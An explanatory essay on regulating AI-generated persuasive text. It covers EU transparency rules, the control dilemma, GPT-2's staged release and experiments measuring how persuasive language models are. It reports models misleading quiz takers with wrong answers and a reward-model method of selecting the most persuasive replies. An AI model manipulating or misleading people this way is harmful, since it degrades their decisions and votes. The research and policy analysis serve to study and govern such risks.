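# Regulating AI systems that write persuasive and social text: the case for making rules as the technology develops

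## What these systems write, and whom a rule can bind

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. So do many products whose users never learn which model they are using, including sales assistants on shop websites, drafting tools in email programs and companion apps on phones. Much of the output is computer code, summaries and homework help, but some of it can influence what people believe, what they buy, how they vote and whom they confide in. Lawmakers, election authorities and AI companies have begun to make rules for that part. A rule may be a contract term, a requirement for a visible label or hidden mark, or a ban, and each kind binds different parties.

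The simplest thing these systems write is an argument. A model can make the case against a tax in a few seconds, then rewrite it for a pensioner or a shopkeeper. Campaigns have gone further and used models to converse with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), AI platforms were training bots before the American midterm elections of November 2026 to sound like a particular candidate and exchange personalised text messages with thousands of voters at once. The bots also collected information about what each voter wanted, for use in later messages. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion sells such bots, described the product as a "trained AI employee" that can answer questions on police reform, education or taxes. Others in the political texting trade doubted that AI would improve a medium they considered limited and annoying. Campaigns were still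 experimenting in late October, when CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that they were using the bots to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have begun to deploy AI sales agents and to place sponsored content inside chatbot conversations. Customers use models to write complaints to companies. Companion chatbots, which sustain a friendship or romance with the user, have attracted tens of millions of people. Microsoft created an early and very large one, Xiaoice, in Asia in 2014. Its designers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation, and an in-house study reported an average of 23 per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) saw such attachments as a channel for advertising and politics.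 They imagined a user asking a virtual partner what to have for dinner and hearing the name of a restaurant that had paid for the mention, which no longer looks far-fetched now that chatbots carry sponsored content. They also imagined the partner asking what the user thought of a televised debate, then steering the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate.

A system can also change people's minds when nobody designed it to. Burtell and Woodside cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 was checking the company's LaMDA model for discriminatory language and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. A rule that applied only when a company meant to influence people would miss such cases.

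### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by means the person could recognise and weigh, chiefly reasons and evidence. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Coercion forces the choice, usually with a threat. Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line. A leaflet that gives the cost per household and cites the source of the figure is persuasion. A message to a recent widow hinting that her husband would have been ashamed of a "no" vote is manipulation. A landlord who threatens to evict tenants unless they vote "yes" is coercing them.

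*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both manipulation and legitimate persuasion, which it calls "rational persuasion". Reserving the word for the legitimate kind suits a discussion of rules better, because rule-makers mostly want to leave argument alone and restrict the rest. The paper defines manipulative output as text likely to shape people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Coercion by AI seemed largely hypothetical to El-Sayed and colleagues, and most of the rules for generated text concern persuasion and manipulation.

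Those two are hard to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they define it as bypassing reason, tricking people or putting pressure on them. None of the three fits every case. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits subliminal advertising. But the widow can probably see that somebody is trying to make her feel guilty, and most people would still call the message manipulative. A definition that covers every non-rational influence is too broad. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, yet it is far from obvious that it manipulates anyone. Accounts based on trickery don't easily cover nagging, which deceives nobody. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, have concluded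 that no strict definition is possible and that influences lie on a continuum with no clear boundary.

Even true statements may be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die, and philosophers dispute whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating the patient. A campaign bot that picks the accurate figure most likely to move each voter raises the same question thousands of times a day. Real conversations also mix the two kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

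Legislators may need a less exact definition of manipulation than philosophers do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, argues that an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments ought to regulate. European Union guidance on banned AI practices is similarly practical. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary (2025), lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as to reason, provided that it explains the AI system's objectives and functioning. Regulators can therefore test for openness without deciding which emotions are reasonable.

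### One message, from the model to the reader

Anna Berg, an invented candidate, is running for mayor of a city in the European Union and wants the tram. Her campaign buys a tool from a small software firm. The tool writes social media posts and answers voters' text messages by sending requests to a large AI company's language model.

The AI company is a provider, meaning that it develops the model and puts it on the market. The nearest rule is the company's own usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Such a policy might forbid impersonating a candidate or targeting voters by their state of health. It works like a contract, and the company can close the account of a customer who breaks it. If Berg's campaign instead downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run on their own machines, it needs no account that a provider could close.

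The other rule that can apply this early is a requirement to watermark the text, which relies on the way language models write. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process with the longer text. After "The tram will make our city", the model might give "quieter" 30 per cent, "cleaner" 25 and "richer" 10, and any of them would fit. A text watermark uses a secret key to bias these draws slightly, so that the passage reads normally but software can later detect the pattern.

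The small software firm is a provider too, because it sells a finished system under its own name. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, providers of systems must put machine-readable marks on generated text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage companies that supply just a model to build marks in. Yet the words are chosen wherever the model runs, which in Berg's case is on the AI company's computers. The law therefore binds a firm that may have to ask its supplier for the watermark. According to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the smaller firm may rely on its supplier's mark but remains responsible for showing that the system complies. A campaign that built its own chatbot on an open-weight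 model would become a provider itself and take on the same duty.

Berg's campaign is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system for its own purposes. Rules for deployers can require a label that readers can see. Election law also applies here because it already regulates campaigns. The AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and the tram is plainly such a matter. A post that said only "Vote Berg on Sunday" would probably be exempt, because the European Commission excludes short texts that convey no real knowledge, opinion or fact. A long post would probably be exempt too if a member of staff had properly checked it, including its facts, and someone held editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that handled every post this way could therefore publish only AI-written posts and label none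 of them.

The deployer is not always easy to identify. If the campaign hires an agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI, the guidelines' example of a company that commissions an advertisement suggests that the agency, rather than the campaign, is the deployer. A supporter who generates posts about the tram in a purely personal capacity has no labelling duty.

The next party is the platform, the social network that carries the post. A platform that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act, and the European Commission can only strongly encourage it to preserve marks and labels. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, does regulate the largest platforms directly, but its provision on marking realistic fakes lists images, audio and video. It covers a forged recording of Berg's opponent but not a written post with the same false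 content.

Finally, a rule can address the effect a message has on its reader. A ban on manipulation does not depend on labels or marks. It forbids supplying or using a system that influences people in certain ways, whichever firm wrote the software. It is hard to define which effects are bad enough to ban. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), separates two harms. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, and on their account it occurs whenever someone tries to manipulate, even without success. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or action is against the person's interest. The AI Act's ban, as they read it, mainly concerns outcomes and applies only where significant harm results or is likely. The widow who votes for the tram out of guilt has suffered a process harm,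 but it is doubtful that one vote in a local election is a significant harm to her. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for a society, which a test applied to one person at a time would tend to miss.

### Published posts and private conversations

Berg's tool writes a post for the social network, which is a fixed text that anyone can read. It also exchanges private text messages with voters, and each reply depends on what the voter has just written. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons for treating such exchanges as a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach in real time, it can influence someone over a long period in steps too small to notice, and it holds so many conversations that humans don't review most of them. Experiments are needed to measure how much this affects what people believe.

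Privacy also affects who can object. Berg's opponent can read her post, check the cost of the tram and publish a reply, and a journalist can compare this week's post with last week's. Outsiders see the text messages only if a voter passes them on or the companies that handle them open their records. Privacy also makes it harder to monitor chatbots for manipulation, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, a monitor needs access to what the model wrote.

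Many rules apply to only one of the two. The AI Act's labelling duty for text covers published text, which the European Commission interprets as text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read. It doesn't cover private correspondence or a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who asked. A separate duty covers conversation. It requires the provider to ensure that people interacting directly with a system are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, must also disclose whom it is acting for. Berg's campaign is therefore responsible for the label on the post, and the software firm is responsible for the notice in the chat.

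Some messages do not fit clearly into either category. Suppose the tool sends 40,000 opening texts, each worded for one recipient. The campaign has addressed a large public, but each text has only one reader, so it is unclear whether anything has been published. Or suppose a volunteer asks the tool for a reply, reviews it and sends it to a voter from a personal phone. The guidelines do not count this as direct interaction with AI, because a person reviewed and sent the text. Nobody has published the text either. Neither duty to inform the voter seems to apply, though the model may have written every word. The provider must still mark the output, but the mark is for software to detect, and the voter will not see it.

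## The argument for writing rules while the technology develops

Lawmakers could decide now that voters have a right to know when a model wrote the message a volunteer sent them. They could also wait to see whether campaigns work this way often enough to matter. People who would rather not wait usually reason roughly as follows:

1. The harms of a new technology become visible late, after many people have used it for some time.
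2. Systems and habits harden early. Companies build products on the technology and users come to depend on them, so change is already expensive when the harm appears.
3. Rules that lawmakers write at that point arrive too late to prevent the harm, or fit badly because they have to work around existing products and habits.
4. Lawmakers should therefore write rules while the technology is still developing.

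The conclusion does not quite follow, because if harms become visible late, lawmakers who act early have little idea what they are preventing. The argument holds only if they can still write rules that do more good than harm, and most of the disagreement is about whether they can.

### The control dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The philosopher Marvin Croy recounts Collingridge's main example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee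 the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

The dilemma is much better known than Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions that were easy to correct, so that a mistake would be discovered quickly and cheaply, do little damage and cost little to undo. This meant keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, moving in small steps and continuing to monitor a technology after it was established. He was wary of projects with long lead times and high capital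 costs, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle. He also distrusted experts who served the large organisations that commissioned their advice.

Under Collingridge's test, a provider needs to take far more care before publishing a text generator's weights (its trained parameters) than before offering a model through customer accounts, even if the two models are equally likely to do harm. The provider can change its usage policy for customer accounts overnight, but it cannot take back published weights.

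Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee air pollution, it was just as impossible to estimate the cost of monitoring it. Croy resolves this by treating foresight as a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the petrol car in 1908, because so much about cars was already known. Language models probably resemble the electric car in this respect. Fraud, propaganda and flattery are old, so people could list the likely abuses of generated text before many had happened, but it was much harder to predict how common or effective they would be.

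The historical record also only partly supports the claim that late rules come too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Industrial countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, yet pollution control has roughly kept pace with the growth in traffic and industry. Late control tended to work where people already understood well how a technology did harm, even if the technology was new. It was harder where the harm depended on how people responded to an invention, and where a single name covered a loose collection of capabilities. The article lists artificial intelligence as one such collection.

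Regulators can measure the lead in a litre of petrol, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a bot contributed to a voter's change of mind. If they wait, they are therefore less likely to catch up with persuasive AI than they were with cars. Their early guesses will also be worse, so the difficulty of measurement does not clearly favour acting early.

### Early, in step, or built in

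People who want rules "as the technology develops" may mean any of three things. Anna Berg's text-messaging tool can illustrate them.

Whether regulation is early depends on the date of the first rule. A parliament that banned bots from texting voters before any campaign had bought one would be regulating early, even if it never reviewed the ban.

Regulating in step with a technology means revising the rules as it develops, and this can begin late. An election authority might first require campaigns to report how many voters their bots had contacted, then tighten or drop the requirement as the reports came in. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the difficulty this approach addresses the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls the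 remedy adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls. The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary document on how to meet a legal duty, is an existing example. Collingridge's advice is closer to adaptive governance than to early action as such.

A rule can be built into the technology itself. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that the architecture of a technology regulates behaviour much as law does. The firm that sells Berg's tool could make every conversation open with a notice that the voter is talking to a machine, and give the campaign no way to switch it off. Such a rule needs little policing. But engineers may settle its details without any legislator reviewing them, and it can become difficult to change, like any other part of a system. Once thousands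 of products relied on one format for hidden marks, a regulator who had chosen the wrong format would face the control dilemma again.

A government can accept any of these proposals without the others. For example, it might require labels at once and leave the design to companies, or prescribe a design only after years of experience.

### Two experiments from 2019

In *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements* (2019), Joseph Bullock and Miguel Luengo-Oroz called for early rules after testing how cheaply they could imitate a politician. Both worked at UN Global Pulse, a United Nations innovation initiative. They split the English transcripts of 7,507 General Assembly speeches from 1970 to 2015 into 283,593 paragraphs. They used an AWD-LSTM, a neural network that processes text in order and retains information about what came before. It had already been trained on Wikipedia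 articles to model general English, and they trained it further on the speeches, which is called fine-tuning. This took under 13 hours on rented processors and cost as little as $7.80.

Given the opening of a sentence or paragraph, the model wrote the next 50 to 100 words. On regular General Assembly subjects such as nuclear disarmament, about 90 per cent of the passages were coherent. Hostile passages about refugees and immigrants took several attempts to generate, and about 60 per cent were acceptable examples of hostile text.

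The published samples are less impressive than those percentages suggest. After an opening that called refugees terrorists, the model soon returned to the diplomatic language of its training material and wrote of solidarity and humanitarian duty. A statement in the Secretary-General's name about attacks in Mogadishu expressed the hope that the country's children would be "left alone in the process of rebuilding their societies". Bullock and Luengo-Oroz left a systematic assessment of quality to future work and did not test the passages on readers, so the experiment gives a price for plausible political text but no estimate of its effect.

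They concluded that laws to limit the risks were urgently needed, but did not say what those laws should contain. Their other suggestions were somewhat more specific. They wanted researchers to map the effects on human rights, institutions to monitor generated content, and governments and technology companies to plan together for critical situations.

Imitating a politician has since become even easier. An ordinary chatbot can write a passable General Assembly speech without fine-tuning, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that hundreds of millions of people now interact with AI-generated content every day. Bullock and Luengo-Oroz were right in 2019 that such text would become easy to produce, but a legislator who believed them then would still have had to guess which uses to forbid.

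OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, tried a different response to the same worry. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It instead released a version with 124 million parameters, followed by larger versions in May (355 million) and August (774 million) and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

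OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was the right one. It also urged governments to monitor AI's social impact and measure progress in the capabilities of AI systems, so that later decisions could rest on better evidence.

The intervals did produce some evidence. By August, OpenAI reported, Cornell University researchers had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In November OpenAI published credibility scores out of ten for three sizes of the model: 6.07 for the medium version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. The small gain from the last step made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute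 of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Holding back the model delayed others only briefly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. A few organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, adopted similar staged releases, but this restraint was fragile. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted computers in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

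Critics disagreed about how much caution GPT-2 had deserved. EFF, the American digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without detailed analysis while refusing access to the public and academics. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had staged the release of its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI had also judged its own model and chosen the partners who studied it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who received early access, which would let auditors publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

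GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, and anyone can now download far more capable models. Its staged release is still useful as a small trial of regulating a technology as it develops, with time for study between releases. Each release was irreversible, but the models were weak enough that mistakes would do little harm. The episode gives much less support to the idea that one company can hold a technology back until lawmakers are ready.

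### The case against waiting

In 2023, Burtell and Woodside pointed to companion chatbots and other systems that already influenced people. They argued that society should not wait for a breaking point, partly because they did not expect the market to prevent one. Companies will lose customers if their assistants tell obvious falsehoods, but they have little reason to stop those assistants from persuading people or telling falsehoods that customers are unlikely to notice.

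They also worried that a system talking to millions of people at once might change opinion faster than political institutions could respond. Ideas usually spread more slowly, as people persuade one another. Such a system may also be impossible to recall because, unlike stolen uranium, stolen model weights can be copied across the internet. Developers were giving many models away anyway. Burtell and Woodside estimated that an open model the size of GPT-3 would run on rented processors for less than $20 an hour.

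The point about copying is good evidence that some decisions become difficult to reverse early on. The rest of the case depends more on forecasts. Burtell and Woodside did not show that any system was close to being more persuasive than, say, 99 per cent of people, the condition for the worst outcomes they describe. Experiments have since directly measured how persuasive generated text is. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that manipulative AI content works in real-world settings. Some theoretical work and simulations suggest that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of changing people's minds will restrict its impact.

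Burtell and Woodside considered prohibition, identification of AI systems, truthful AI and legal remedies, and thought that none of them would work completely. A complete ban on persuasive AI would have to cover a large share of all AI, because almost anything can persuade. Their example is the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that people will think better of Thailand. Labels identifying AI systems are easier to require, but people may still be persuaded by a system that they know is artificial. Developers might feasibly train a system to avoid statements that it could have recognised as probably false, but Burtell and Woodside thought it much harder to stop a system from misleading people with true statements. Their argument therefore supports urgent work on rules more strongly than it supports any particular rule.

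People who build text generators have suggested rules of their own. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language and computing, asked its special interest groups to report on the possible harms of their work. In October 2024 Emiel van Miltenburg, then chair of the text generation group, surveyed its mailing list of 400 to 500 people, and he published the results in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025). Only 23 people answered. The survey didn't ask whether they worked in universities or companies, and van Miltenburg presumes that they don't represent the membership. The results show which ideas were circulating among these specialists, but not how many of them supported each one.

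The respondents saw a role for universities, governments, the research community, the professional community and the registries that administer website names. Van Miltenburg lists their proposals together, and only some clearly belong to a particular body. Governments would regulate against particular harms. Registries would enforce guidelines against content farms, which are websites that publish generated text in bulk. Researchers who publish papers would have to explain the risks of their work, and ethics boards would review proposals. Other suggestions were compulsory labels for generated content, ethical guidelines for developers, and compulsory documents describing each model's strengths, weaknesses and training data. The labels and the government regulations would be the most likely to affect Berg's campaign directly.

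### Objections to early rules

Two of the 23 respondents doubted that the subject deserved special attention. One said that malicious use was not specific to text generation, and the other compared the question to asking about the dangers of matches or a hammer. Van Miltenburg replied that researchers in a privileged position should consider how their work affects society. That is a good reason for researchers to think about harm, but it does not show that the law needs a new rule.

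A more developed version of the same doubt is that existing law may be enough. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, observes that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that existing authorities already cover. A swindler who uses a model to write letters, for example, is still committing fraud. Hiring more investigators may do more against such crimes than passing another statute.

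Burtell and Woodside reply with an example from advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American rules against deceptive advertising, does not evaluate "puffery" such as the claim that something is the best product ever, presumably because customers recognise it as sales talk. They might take the same words more seriously from a personal assistant they had trusted for a year. Burtell and Woodside also knew of no successful major liability case over AI as of 2023. The gap is wider in politics, because consumer law protects buyers and does not cover a voter who is persuaded to change her mind. The message that made a widow feel guilty about the tram might also contain no false statements.

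*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends collecting reports of harm from systems already in use and reviewing regulators' existing powers to find out where new ones are needed. It is probably sensible to start with these steps, which means collecting information early while leaving open whether new prohibitions should follow.

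Early rules may also write a wrong guess into law. Suppose a parliament had used GPT-2 as its benchmark in 2019 and required a licence for every language model with more than a billion parameters. The threshold would have briefly singled out the most advanced models, but it would now cover small models that run on a phone. It would also never have distinguished a companion chatbot from a translation tool. Real legislatures have made similar mistakes. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research as the science advanced. *Architecture Without an Architect* says that early efforts to regulate cyberspace sometimes overreached.

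Bommasani and colleagues would let regulators adjust such thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measure itself. They also point out that lawmakers who do nothing leave other people's early choices in place. Decisions made in the first years of the internet limited what later policymakers could do, and AI developers are making comparable decisions now.

Another reply is that the first rules should help governments identify and study the risks of AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes 15 regulatory goals with this purpose. If a duty to report turns out to be pointless, it will have caused some paperwork, and lawmakers can repeal it knowing more than they did before. A mistaken ban is harder to detect, because it may prevent the uses that would have shown it to be unnecessary. Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used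 demands for more evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. These examples justify some suspicion when AI companies make such demands, but the comparison is limited because the evidence against smoking in 1965 was much stronger than the present evidence that chatbots sway elections.

Some critics would accept new rules but want them to target harms rather than technologies. A law against deceiving voters about the date of an election applies to leaflets, telephone calls and bots, and it will not become obsolete when bots change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports this view. If a technology does good or harm depending on its use, rules aimed at the technology itself are difficult to enact and may miss the problem. Rules that use a broad term such as "artificial intelligence" are more difficult still, because the term can cover harmless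 activities and leave out dangerous ones.

But the same article points out that rules about use are hard to enforce. Regulators must watch many people instead of a few companies, and may interfere with liberties that those people value. To enforce a rule against only harmful persuasion, an authority would have to find private conversations and judge the effects of each one. Some protective measures also have to start with the technology, such as text watermarks, which only whoever runs the model can add. Lawmakers can therefore define the wrong without mentioning AI and still place a few technical duties on the companies able to perform them, though those duties are the part of the law most likely to need revision.

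The remaining objection is that if developers help to write the rules, the rules may end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. Regulators need the developers' knowledge, particularly in the early years. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. Collingridge had a similar worry about experts. Genus and Stirling recount his example of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

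Waiting would not remove this danger. As a technology spreads, more businesses and users have a stake in keeping it as it is, and they can pay for more lobbying. Regulators who act early face less of this pressure but have less independent research to check developers' claims against. Either way, they need evidence from people who do not work for the companies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. Some independent evidence already reaches American agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined public comments on federal AI policy and found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law than other commenters. Citation counts cannot show whose evidence the agencies relied on in their decisions.

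## What experiments show about the persuasive power of generated text

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same plan. Researchers pay people to take a survey and ask how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants then chat with a language model instructed to change their minds, while a control group has no persuasive conversation. Everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average difference between the groups, in points on the scale.

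In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments of this kind, testing 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK across 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about ten points in conversation, compared with about seven when people only read a 200-word message by the same model. Anna Berg's texting tool would therefore probably persuade more of the people it reached than her posts would, if voters kept talking to it. A month after the conversations, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

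Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Their experiments, published in Nature in December 2025, took place before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured the candidate being promoted and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate. Results in Canada and Poland were similar. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the researchers measured stated intentions, which may differ from how people vote.

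### What a few points mean

Suppose 1,000 people rate Berg's tram from 0 to 100, and a model's argument raises the average by four points. All 1,000 could have moved four points, or 100 could have moved forty points while the rest stayed where they were, so we can't conclude that 40 people changed their minds. The number who now favour the tram depends on where they started. If they were spread evenly along the scale, with about ten people at each point, a uniform four-point shift would carry about 40 of them past the middle. If most people started near either end, it would carry far fewer.

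Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, made a similar conversion with real data. A single persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When they treated one of the questions as a vote on a proposal, the shift was 21 percentage points. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so a similar conversation about abortion would probably change far fewer votes.

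### Models against human persuaders

A ten-point shift is easier to judge when compared with what a human persuader could achieve in the same chat. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Some of their 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money by steering them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For half of the quiz takers who had a persuader, that persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

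In 67.5 per cent of cases, quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. Those paired with Claude got 82 per cent right when it argued for the correct answer and 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues later tested DeepSeek v3, which did not clearly outperform the human persuaders overall but was better at misleading people.

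Claude's lead also shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant to its wrong answers. Quiz takers who had seen through one false argument followed Claude less often afterwards. Voters may get less of this protection, since few false political claims are as easy to spot as a wrong trivia answer.

At the end of 2025 it was still reasonable to doubt that models were generally more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Researchers have since tested stronger models against more skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with several groups of people on ten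 questions of British policy. One group was the best performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers. Another was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group |
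|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching raised their score by an amount that chance could explain. None of the 275 workers and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

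The advantage a campaign would gain by using AI instead of human persuaders may be smaller than in the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, but a campaign volunteer can paste in prepared answers. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a text message from a friend may work better than one from a stranger.

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, when 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore gain most by holding such conversations shortly before polling day. Researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

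### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models are more persuasive, but post-training, the stage after initial training in which a developer shapes how a model responds, can matter more than size. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing power in initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were roughly equal in size and OpenAI had changed only the post-training.

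To measure how much training could increase persuasiveness, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of two open-weight models from Meta by 2.3 points on average. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing.

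Personalisation, which features in many warnings about AI propaganda, added less than half a point on average and never more than one. Some versions used a participant's age, gender, party and stated reasons for their opinion. However, Akbulut and colleagues note that another study found messages tailored to psychological profiles significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, perhaps because that study defined and applied personalisation differently.

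Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than this general instruction. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

The contest with the debaters tests this explanation more directly. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited some models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the experiment cannot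 fully separate their effects, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

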